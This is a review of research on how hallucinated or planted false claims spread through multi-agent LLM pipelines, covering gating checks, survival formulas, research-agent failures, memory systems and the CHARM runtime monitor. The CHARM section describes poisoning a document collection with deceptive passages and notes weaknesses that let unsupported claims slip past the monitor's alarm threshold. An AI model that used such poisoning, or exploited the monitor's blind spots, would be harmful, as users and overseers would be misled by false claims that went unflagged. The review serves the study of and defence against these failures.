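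These filters would do little against the invented Chinese survey. The survey was relevant to the question, and a reviewer who saw only the final answer of 29% would have had no reason to think that answer was off topic. Someone would have to look for the survey report, or a later round would have to include a search for it, to catch the error.

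## How a false figure changes form along a chain of agents

In the debate about fights at school, the false figure of 29% stayed the same from turn to turn, so anyone who doubted it could have searched for it. But the agents in a chain usually have different jobs, and each one rewrites what it receives, so a false number may become unrecognizable.

### From a cost to a story about the business

Singh and Pawar illustrate this with Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount a company spends making the products it sells. The true cost is $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports $71.2 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an increase of 8.3% on the previous year. The writer describes the increase as "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no source documents and can only check whether the report is internally consistent, so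 it approves the report because it finds no contradictions.

The report now contains three doubtful claims, and each needs a different check. Anyone with the company's filing can look up the cost. To check the growth rate, they also need to find the previous year's cost and calculate the change. The supply chain claim is the hardest to check, because the disruptions may have been real even if they did not cause this increase. Singh and Pawar argue that the original claim no longer exists in checkable form by the end of the chain. That overstates what happens in their own example, where the writer's sentence still includes the $71.2 billion.

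Their experiments used 140 of the 150 expert-annotated questions about company filings in FinanceBench, leaving out ten without numerical answers. Software planted 346 errors in the researcher's output, two or three per question, before the analyst read it. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and moved percentages by 3 to 12 points. The Boeing figure is only 12.8% too high, so it can't have come from these rules. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

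### Detection at each stage

Two detectors checked the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, acting as a forensic auditor without reference figures. The other was a program that compared the numbers with FinanceBench's answers and evidence, and with the researcher's text before the software changed it.

| Errors detected in the output of | GPT-4o | Matching program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
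| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline happened before the reviewer, and the largest drop was from researcher to analyst. A better judge helps, at least on the researcher's output, where Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0%. All the judges that Singh and Pawar compared at that stage caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, probably because a shift of several points often looks odd, while a large company's costs could easily be 15% higher. Singh and Pawar did not run Qwen on the later stages, but they projected from the other detectors' decline that it would catch 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report.

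These detection rates are reported without false-alarm rates. A judge that flagged half of all numbers at random would also catch about half of the errors. The loss of detectability is also less permanent than Singh and Pawar suggest. In their appendix, 23 errors were caught by at least one detector, went unnoticed at a later stage, and then became detectable again.

A bigger difficulty is that some errors probably dropped out of the text when the writer condensed the analysis to the required 300 to 500 words. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, the planted figure appeared in 96.8% of the researcher's texts, 92.2% of the analyst's, 65.9% of the writer's and 60.7% of the final reports. The detection rates are percentages of all 346 errors, so an error that the writer omitted would count as missed by the detectors. Some of the 82 errors that neither detector found at the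 end may therefore not appear in the finished reports.

The count of surviving figures has the opposite fault. It includes only figures within 2% of the planted number. A report that drops the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% increase is therefore classed as clean, although the increase still depends on the false cost. The count misses the change of form that the experiment is meant to study.

### Gates at every hand-off

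Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline. One had no checks, and another compared the final report with reference values. The third made the same comparison after each of the first three agents. When one of these intermediate checks found a wrong number, it flagged the number and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every hand-off |
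|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality of the report (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The drop to 16.2% is large, and gates that can correct a number clearly help. But the experiment doesn't support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. By design, the end check could detect errors but not correct them, so the first two pipelines produced their reports in the same way. The 2.3-point difference between them can only be chance variation between runs.

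A fairer end check would send the report back to the writer with the correct cost. Early gates might still work better, because the writer could replace the $71.2 billion without correcting the growth rate, but nobody has measured how much better.

The loss of quality is also uncertain. Singh and Pawar put it at 0.51 points by comparing the gated pipeline with the end check, but it is only 0.23 compared with no check. The two ungated pipelines differ by 0.28, which again must be chance. The evaluator judged internal consistency without seeing the true figures, so a coherent report about a false cost could get full marks. Some of the loss is real, though, because in 87 of the 266 cases in which a gate caught an error, the next agent dropped the false figure without adding the right one, leaving a gap in the analysis.

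The corrections in the first two columns are odd, since the later agents had no documents to check the figures against. Perhaps the researcher had given some figures twice and the software had changed only one mention of each.

The gates had a set of reference values for each question, which a real pipeline may lack. A company that runs such a chain will often have the filing but no list of right answers. Its gate would first have to find the correct line in the filing, and could pick the wrong year or the wrong business division. The 16.2% is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

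### Testing the survival formula

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for a chain of n agents with a gate after each agent except the last:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

Here sₖ is the share of errors that gate k fails to catch. The three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7%, so the formula gives a survival rate of 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%. The measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and to numbers that agents wrote in a different format.

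The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors. The other two caught only 5 of the remaining 85, so the three together caught 266 (76.9%) and missed 80 (23.1%). Multiplying the rates assumes that the second gate catches 51.7% of whatever gets past the first, but the first gate had already flagged nearly everything that the second one flagged. This is to be expected when gates make the same comparison, since a number in a format that gets past one gate will usually get past the next.

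The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

P(pass all) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2 | passed 1) × P(pass 3 | passed 1 and 2)

The last two factors together are 80/85, so the result is 85/346 × 80/85, which is the observed 23.1%.

Fewer errors than that survived, because figures drop out of reports even when no gate removes them. The formula leaves this out. With no gates, every sₖ is 1, so the formula predicts that all errors survive, but only 60.7% did in the pipeline without checks. As a rough estimate, if the 80 unflagged errors survived at the same rate, about 49 of them, or 14% of all errors, would reach the final report. A few flagged errors that the next agent kept would account for the rest of those that survived.

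The overlap matters most in longer chains. Singh and Pawar predict 8% to 12% survival for six agents with gates, but more gates of the same kind would catch little that the first missed. The money would be better spent on a different kind of gate, such as one that recalculates every growth rate.

Singh and Pawar also advise investing in the first gate, because it catches the most. This is sensible, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes supporting evidence from Barrak, who found that in a chain of planner, executor and critic, a flawed plan in the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors they received. But Singh and Pawar never ran their chain with the first gate alone. After that gate, the planted figure still appeared in 70.2% of the analysts' texts. The big fall, to 24.6%, came in the writer's text, after the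 second gate had flagged many of the same figures again. Repeating a correction may have helped more than the formula suggests.

Some analysts may also have mentioned the false figure to correct it, and a search for the number doesn't distinguish corrections from repetitions. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar fault in an experiment where three agents planned a trip and the automatic judge penalized them for reporting each other's mistakes.

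### Predicting a whole system from single agents

A more careful way to build such a prediction is to measure how strongly each agent reacts to a false input. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run every task twice, with and without a planted error. A judge model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, from 0 to 1, on four kinds of error. For each agent they fit two sets of numbers:

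x_in = A f  and  x_out = M x_in

The vector f collects the differences that arrive from the planted error and from earlier agents. A describes how much of these enters the agent's input, and M describes how much of that reaches its output. To predict the end of a chain, the software feeds each agent's predicted output into the next agent's equation. For example, with a single kind of error, if one agent passes on half of a difference and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, the final output should show 40% of the original difference. If an error can take several routes, the contributions from each route add up.

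The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well. Their rank correlation with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was between 0.83 and 0.85 for three Qwen models. The best simpler method, which predicted the final output directly from the planted error, reached between 0.36 and 0.58. The predicted sizes were much less accurate, off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 or 0.26. A developer could use the method to find the most fragile arrangement of agents, but not to guarantee a particular survival rate.

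### A chain in which the hallucination score fell

*Hallucination Cascade*, by Jamshidi and colleagues, seems to contradict the idea that hallucinations snowball. It covers 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the prompt and all the earlier outputs, then wrote a refined answer. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

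To calculate the score, software splits an answer into atomic claims and compares them with reference facts. A judge model also estimates the probability that each claim is correct, an unsupported inference, a fabrication, a logical contradiction or inconsistent with its context. The method combines these results into a number between 0 and 1 for each claim, then averages those numbers over the answer. The amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, so a value below 1 means the score fell. It was 0.645 for three agents and 0.837 for two.

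An average like this can improve even if the agents correct nothing. Suppose a history of the library contains eight true claims that score 0 and two false ones that score 1, so its hallucination score is 0.2. If the next agent adds ten true claims and keeps both false ones, the score falls to 0.1 and the amplification factor is 0.5.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. They classed 35.2% of the transitions as corrections and 19.4% as weakened hallucinations. In 21.3% a hallucination persisted unchanged, and in 7.3% it got worse. Another 11.4% were deletions, and in 3.8% a later agent spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim. These last cases may help explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score improved.

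### Depth or a change of model

The published averages show that GPT-5.3 always went first in the chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. GPT-5.3's average over the whole experiment, 0.417564, is exactly the average of the first agents' scores, and Llama's average, 0.272413, is exactly the score of the last agent in the chains of three. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could therefore be due to the later agents' position, or simply to Llama scoring better than GPT-5.3 on this measure.

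The confusion also affects the mathematical model in *Hallucination Cascade*, in which each score is a fixed multiple α of the previous one plus a constant. If α is below 1, the score settles, and each drop is smaller than the one before. DeepSeek's average implies a score of about 0.352 for the middle agent, which makes the first drop 0.071 and the second 0.079. Because the second drop is larger, the α that fits is above 1, at about 1.12. Two drops are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that the score is settling.

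A further experiment tried the three models in all six orders, which goes some way towards separating depth from model.

| Order | Final hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3, Llama-3-70B | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, Llama-3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| Llama-3-70B, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.304 | 0.781 |
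| Llama-3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

The last model mattered a great deal. Both orders ending with Llama scored better than both ending with DeepSeek, which scored better than both ending with GPT-5.3. Depth in the chain seems to matter too. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it wrote first and averaged 0.332 when it wrote last. Replacing it with Llama in the last position lowers the average to 0.267, so a little more than half of the total improvement comes from depth and the rest from the change of model. This split is approximate, because the same order scored 0.272 in the main experiment and 0.263 in this one.

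The last column shows that the chains with the fewest apparent hallucinations were also the least accurate, and the ranking of the orders is almost exactly reversed. One explanation is that Llama wrote safer, vaguer text.

The design of *Hallucination Cascade* includes chains with planted errors, but the results section gives no separate figures for them or for the longer chains of five and seven agents. Figures for the planted-error chains would have allowed the most direct comparison with Singh and Pawar.

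### What could reconcile the two results

The two experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. In Singh and Pawar's chain without checks, the share of texts that contained the planted figure also fell, from 96.8% to 60.7%. This decline shows that errors can become less common from agent to agent while most of the original ones still reach the reader. The ratio of the two shares, 0.63, is close to the amplification factor of 0.645, but this is a coincidence because the two studies measure different things.

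Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what a later agent knows. An agent that reads a false statement about photosynthesis can correct it from its training, and it can see from the original prompt what the answer is for. Few models will have memorized one line of a company's accounts, and the agents in Singh and Pawar's chain had no filing to consult. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) makes a similar argument in its title, where "re-derivability" means that a later agent can work out the right value for itself.

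An agent can adopt an earlier agent's error even when it has the evidence to answer correctly. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested this by giving the later agent enough evidence to answer a question and changing only the message from the agent before it. With the message present, agents abandoned up to 32% of their correct answers. In 94% of audited cases, the agent switched to the specific wrong answer in the message, so confusion alone does not explain the errors.

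The effect of a false input also depends on how many agents receive it. Yu and colleagues planted errors in six kinds of workflow that answered questions from several documents. When all the agents that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others still had the true version. Singh and Pawar changed one agent's output, but the later agents had nothing else to read, so in effect the whole chain received the error.

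The agents' instructions also differ. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents refined an answer, which encourages them to look for faults, whereas an analyst asked to calculate a growth rate has no particular reason to question the cost. In ordinary multi-agent work, agents seem to rarely repair one another's errors. *MASIF* (2026) traces local errors in such systems and finds that the agent responsible corrected 20.3% of them, a manager or planner redirected the work in 9.8% of cases, and a later agent repaired the error in only 1.4%.

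Planted errors may behave differently from natural ones, since a number that software has shifted by 30% may be easier to notice than a plausible mistake by the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces natural errors through 95 failed runs and reports a median of five recorded hops between the origin of the error and its first visible symptom. In one collection of these runs, fabricated facts took a median of 5 steps to surface and misread observations took 8.5. Among runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, 90% contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. Natural errors can travel a long way, but failed runs alone can't show how often agents correct an error and go on to succeed.

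An experiment could settle much of this by planting the same false cost in several versions of one chain, varying whether the agents have the filing and whether they edit the text or calculate from it.

### Passing data instead of prose

Gates are meant to catch a false figure before it changes form. Agents can also keep the figure in its original form by passing it on as data. The researcher could replace its paragraph with a record that has separate fields for the amount, the currency, the financial year and the page of the filing. The analyst would then calculate the growth rate with a line of code that refers to the amount by name. If a gate later corrected the amount, the software could rerun that line. If the researcher had passed on prose, an agent would have to notice that the 8.3% depends on the cost.

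Singh and Pawar did not test such hand-offs, but they mention one system that supports them. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a Python session that stays open throughout the task. Tables and other results remain there as variables, and the model writes code to work on them. The model's context holds only the variables' names and short descriptions. One agent can place a variable in another's session, or several can share one session and see each other's changes.

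In 30 tasks with stock market data, the full system succeeded on all the queries, all the analyses and 90% of the charts. Without the ability to move variables in and out of the session, success fell to 80% on queries and 40% on charts, mainly because the weaker versions had to write large tables into the context as text. These tests used small samples and single agents, and they measured task success rather than the spread of false claims. Ran and colleagues offer only demonstrations of several agents working together, such as a simulated town whose residents all read the same weather variable.

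An exact hand-off also preserves a false figure. If the researcher misreads the filing, 71.2 is just as wrong in a variable as in a sentence, and it may look more trustworthy. Ordinary Python variables also don't update themselves, so a growth rate that the analyst has already stored stays at 8.3% after someone corrects the cost, unless the code runs again. The page number in the record matters more than the format, because it lets a later agent check the figure against the filing.

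### Checks that the planner writes for each subtask

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VERIMAP, in which a strong model divides a task into subtasks, names the inputs and outputs of each, and writes tests that each output must pass before the pipeline continues. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a judge model. A cheaper model does the subtasks and gets up to three attempts at each to pass all the tests. If it still fails, the strong model reads the record of what happened and makes a new plan.

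One task was to find a value of x that does not solve the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever a is. The cheaper model proposed both 2 and −2. The first is correct because substituting it gives 16 = 0, but substituting −2 makes all the terms cancel, so −2 solves the equation for every a. A general-purpose judge accepted both answers. A test written by VERIMAP's planner caught the mistake by examining the equation after substitution.

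| Accuracy | Plan without checks | Plan with a general judge | VERIMAP | One strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (MultiHopRAG) | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Harder programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Competition mathematics (Olympiads) | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

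The tests helped most where the planner could write them as code. On news questions, the task closest to the Boeing report, nearly all the tests were instructions for a judge, and VERIMAP barely beat a general judge. With o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 as planners, it scored 10 and 14 points below the general judge on that task. A chain may not be necessary at all. GPT-4.1, the planner for the runs in the table, came within half a point of VERIMAP on competition mathematics when working alone (last column).

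Passing every test is weak evidence that an answer is right. On competition mathematics, 58.8% of VERIMAP's answers were wrong, and its tests had accepted nearly all of these (55.4% of all answers). On news questions, 21.8% were wrong, and the tests had again accepted nearly all of them (21.2% of all answers). This is partly because the system keeps trying until an answer passes, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the tests can't detect.

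The Boeing figure could be such an error. A test that recalculates the growth rate from the researcher's output would confirm 8.3%, because the division is right and only the cost is wrong. To catch it, the planner would have to write a test that compares the cost with the filing.

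## How a false claim steers an agent's searches, actions and notes

An agent with web search could check the cost in Boeing's filing, but a false claim in its context can influence what it decides to search for.

### From a false premise to a stored note

Suppose an agent is researching the library's history for the council, and its plan already contains the false opening date. It searches for "Marlow Street library opening ceremony 1921". Including the year pushes pages about 1951 down the results. A neutral query such as "When did the Marlow Street library open?" might have found them.

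One search result is a 1921 newspaper notice about a new reading room on Marlow Street. The room was rented and closed a few years later, but the agent is looking for a library that opened in 1921, so it reads the notice as a report of the library's opening. It then emails the town archive to ask for photographs, and the archive sends a picture of the reading room. Finally, the agent writes in its notes, "Opened 1921, confirmed by local newspaper."

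In the next round, the agent reads the note but not the newspaper. If it finds a page about an opening in 1951, it may conclude that the library was rebuilt that year. The false cost in Singh and Pawar's chain gained no evidence as it moved along, but the library's date is now backed by a real newspaper.

### How often research agents build on false claims

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in six research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report. They reconstructed each run as a series of plans, searches and summaries, then split these into single claims and actions. They used software to compare the claims with the documents the agent had retrieved. A claim counted as fabricated if none of the documents supported it, and as misattributed if it cited a document that did not support it. They also used a judge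 model to look for actions that were based on an earlier hallucination, like the search for a 1921 ceremony.

The test had 100 tasks, half of them with short answers. In 25 of the short-answer tasks, the researchers changed a detail such as a date so that no answer existed, and the agent had to recognize that there was none. Agents had two attempts at each short-answer task.

| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Actions built on a hallucination | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions recognized |
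|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 12% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | 24% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% | 0% | 80% |

Zhan and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of actions rested on an earlier hallucination, even though they had selected tasks on which two other agents hallucinated a lot. The true share may be higher, because the judge received a list of supported earlier claims and had to infer when an action rested on an unsupported one. Even a single misdirected search can do a lot of damage if its result goes into the notes.

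Zhan and colleagues nevertheless describe a "domino effect". They linked hallucinations that seemed to depend on one another and found that, for Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. This is weak evidence that early errors are especially dangerous, because an early error has more later errors to be linked to. Even if errors were spread evenly over a run and any two were equally likely to be linked, the earlier error in a linked pair would fall in the first third 56% of the time.

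The agents also used fewer of the passages they retrieved late in a run, even when those passages were more relevant. In the library example, the agent would be less likely to use a page about 1951 if it found the page after an hour of work than at the start. Zhan and colleagues also report that agents preferred repeated information. Among equally relevant groups of passages, agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. But a group counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, so large groups would have had an advantage even if the agent picked passages at random.

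The last column of the table concerns false premises from the user. Gemini never recognized an impossible question. Qwen and Salesforce did so most often, but they also failed every answerable question, so they may have given up easily.

Many of the false claims in such systems seem to enter when an agent summarizes several documents at once. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checked samples of text from each agent in a research system called AI-Q. It found mistakes in 62.0% of the sampled summaries of search results, compared with 3.8% when the same agent copied out snippets. The comparison is rough, because the study sampled the summaries by sentence and the snippets by search. But if an agent stores the newspaper's own words, "reading room", the pipeline has a chance to catch the misreading in a later round.

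### Finding the step where a failure began

Once the leaflet is wrong, someone has to work out whether the fault lay in the plan, the search or the note. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested whether models can do this. They collected 693 runs from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps, of which 443 ended in a plausible but wrong answer. The step to find was the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right:

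t* = min { t : correcting step t leads to the right answer }

In the first step of one run, the agent assigned the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions. It then passed those labels to a Python program, which ran normally but produced a wrong answer. The labelling step caused the mistake, although the wrong answer first appeared in the program's output.

Liu and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into five categories with 14 subcategories:

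- In planning, an agent invents a fact or sets a goal that does not fit the task.
- In retrieval, it writes a misleading query, finds false material or misrepresents what it found.
- In reasoning, it draws a wrong conclusion or miscalculates.
- In human interaction, it passes on a user's mistake.
- In tool use, it picks the wrong tool, leaves out a necessary one or gives it the wrong input.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of 13 models, finding the right step in 41.1% of the failed runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. It found 64.4% of the reasoning errors but only 25.4% of the planning errors, which matter most for the search loop. Tool errors were the hardest to find. The paper's headline figure of 11.6% for tool errors is the average of five commercial models; Gemini found 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 19.4%.

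These scores are low partly by design, because Liu and colleagues removed easy cases by discarding every run on which four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict. People also found the task difficult, with human annotators initially agreeing on the step in 77.9% of cases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it was shown the run one step at a time and stopped at the first hallucination it reported, but this used more than three times as many tokens. It did worse on longer runs, finding the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with eleven or more, though longer runs also contain more wrong steps to choose from. *Who&When Pro* avoids some of the uncertainty about labels. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then inserts a failure, so the responsible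 step is known in all of its 12,326 failed runs.

### CHARM and its four kinds of cascade

Finding the step afterwards doesn't stop the agent from emailing the archive. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) proposes a monitor called CHARM that runs alongside the agent and can halt it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model fetches documents before it answers. Mishra divides a run into five stages (writing the query, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and the final answer) and distinguishes four ways an error can cascade through them.

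| Cascade | What goes wrong | How Mishra produced it for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Later steps build on a false document | Replaced the top search result with a false version written by GPT-4o |
| Inference | The agent draws a wrong conclusion from sound documents | Added a misleading hint before the reasoning stage |
| Context poisoning | Manipulated outside data corrupts the agent's memory | Inserted deceptive passages into the document collection |
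| Confidence inflation | A tentative claim becomes a certain one | Deleted words such as "possibly" |

CHARM has four components. A fact verifier uses a language-inference model to check whether the documents retrieved at the start support each stage's output. A consistency tracker compares the meaning of the outputs from stage to stage and looks for sudden shifts. A confidence monitor compares the model's confidence at each stage with the level expected from earlier stages. The fourth component combines their scores, each between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if

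0.4 × (lack of support) + 0.4 × (shift in meaning) + 0.2 × (rise in confidence) ≥ 0.55

The software then searches again, has a separate model check the claim, or reruns the agent from the last sound stage.

With these weights, no component can trigger the alarm alone. If a claim has no support but is consistent with the rest of the run, and the model's confidence is steady, the total is only 0.4. The false opening date could easily produce this score. The confidence monitor contributes at most 0.2, so even an extreme rise in confidence can't trigger the alarm unless the other two components add substantially to the total.

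The monitor can also report inflation when a model's confidence is steady. The expected confidence starts at 0.5 and moves slowly towards the observed values, and anything more than 0.15 above it counts as inflation. A model with a steady confidence of 0.9 would set off the monitor at all five stages, because the expected value would still be only 0.7 at the last one. The monitor measures confidence by the probability of the tokens in a stage's last sentence, which depends partly on how predictable the wording is.

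### How far CHARM's results apply to natural failures

Mishra planted errors in 1,500 runs of an agent based on GPT-4o, most of them on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. CHARM detected 89.4% of the errors no later than one stage after they entered. On runs without planted errors, it raised false alarms in 5.3%. (Mishra puts the number of these runs at 500, but the four groups listed add up to 600.)

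The reported 82.1% reduction in "error propagation" is a reduction in wrong final answers:

reduction = 1 − (error rate with CHARM) / (error rate without it)

A checker that examined only the final answer achieved a reduction of 18.5%. Mishra doesn't report the two error rates behind each reduction, but the formula implies that even if every run had failed without CHARM, no more than 17.9% failed with it. With CHARM, the agent must therefore have matched the reference answers exactly at least 82% of the time, which is a high score for questions of this kind. Perhaps most were questions that the agent would have answered correctly without the planted error.

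None of the planted errors began as the agent's own hallucination. The false documents and hints came from outside, and the deceptive passages imitate an attack. Deleting "possibly" doesn't necessarily create a false claim, since the tentative statement may have been true. But the deletion imitates a real risk, because von Recum and colleagues found that a paraphrase that removed expressions of doubt made thinking models less accurate.

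Mishra also ran CHARM on 50 natural failures, in which the agent had given a wrong answer without any interference. It flagged 38 of them, or 76%. The comparable figure for planted errors is 100%, because CHARM flagged all of them at some point before the final answer. After reading the 38 runs, Mishra judged that 34 contained a cascade and four contained unrelated errors. The 12 missed errors appeared only in the final stage, where CHARM had no later stage to compare them with. All 50 runs were known failures, so the pilot could not measure false alarms. It also didn't test whether CHARM's repairs led to right answers.

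The independent checker is the most promising repair. It sees only the original question and the claim, so the agent's note about 1921 would not influence it. It uses a different model and searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and Mishra reports that it resolved 95.2% of the cascades sent to it. But the test questions also came from Wikipedia, so the checker had a reliable source that probably contained the answer, whereas the council's minutes might not be online.

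Closely related false documents also weakened CHARM. When each run included three of them alongside the correct source, detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%. Ordinary searches often return pages that have copied the same mistake.

### False claims in stored memory

Many assistants now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested the software that does this. The test used about 30,000 rounds of generated conversation for 20 fictional users and checked what each system stored, whether it updated old entries, and how well a model answered questions from the stored entries.

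The conversations included false statements by the assistant that the user neither confirmed nor denied. In one example, the assistant congratulated a user and recalled that "your friends Linda and Mark" had been supportive. The user thanked it and mentioned Linda and Joseph. The memory system stored Mark, so the next conversation will start with the assistant's error recorded as a fact about the user.

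| Memory system | True facts stored | Assistant's false statements ignored | Facts correctly updated | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% |

Memobase ignored most of the false statements because it stored very little. But it had the highest share of false answers, presumably because the model guessed when information was missing. MemOS stored more than half of the assistant's false statements but gave the fewest false answers. When Chen and colleagues extended each user's history to a million tokens with irrelevant conversations, MemOS ignored only 28.9% of the false statements.

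Outdated facts also survived. In another example, a user reports that their health has worsened to "Poor", but the system keeps the earlier entry, "Good". The main problem was missed updates, often because the system had never stored the original fact and so had nothing to update. Wrong updates were rare, at about 1% or less.

The conversations are synthetic, and GPT-4o both answered the questions and graded the answers. Real users may correct an assistant that gets a friend's name wrong. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the example of Mark suggests a simple precaution, recording who made each statement and storing an assistant's claim about a user only if the user confirms it.

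Notes can have the same effect within one long task. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue in 2025, its software summarized the earlier messages about every 100 actions, according to The Decoder. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) explains that the model also kept a list of goals. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the player's way. In later remakes, the player has to bring the guard tea, but the original game has no tea, and the model became fixated on finding it.

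Google's report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), calls this "context poisoning". False information about the game spread through the goals and summaries and could take a very long time to remove. It also led the model to adopt a strategy of deliberately letting all the player's Pokémon faint, which returns the player to the nearest Pokémon Center. The false belief about the tea probably came from true statements about the remakes in the model's training data. For a second run, the model was prompted to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game.

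The tea was unusually hard to rule out. The model received some data directly from the game's memory, but data about a game's current state can't show that an item exists nowhere in the game. After each failed search, it was still possible that the tea was somewhere else. An agent looking for a report of the library's 1921 opening would have the same problem. A limit on failed searches, after which the agent must re-examine the goal, might help in both cases, but the Pokémon runs did not test one. The case is also an anecdote, with no comparison run without the false goal.

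### Whether more agents multiply errors

Dividing the research among several agents could keep one agent's false premise out of the others' searches. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In the independent design, agents worked separately and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralized design, agents debated one another. In the centralized design, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. The hybrid design kept the coordinator and also let the agents communicate directly.

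The study is often cited for finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. Kim and colleagues define this "trace-level" amplification as the extra work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in the agents' logs. The figures therefore don't mean that a team fails 17 times as often. The last column below compares failure rates, calculated from the published success rates.

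| Organisation | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. If each of n agents fails independently with probability p, and one failure is enough to spoil the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most n × p, so the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. With three agents and a 10% failure rate, the team fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.7 times as often. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents, so under these assumptions the ratio could not exceed four.

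The trace-level figure had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems, except that it seemed to do more harm on tasks that a single agent already handled well. They used one fixed value per design for all the tasks, so its effect is hard to separate from the other differences between the designs.

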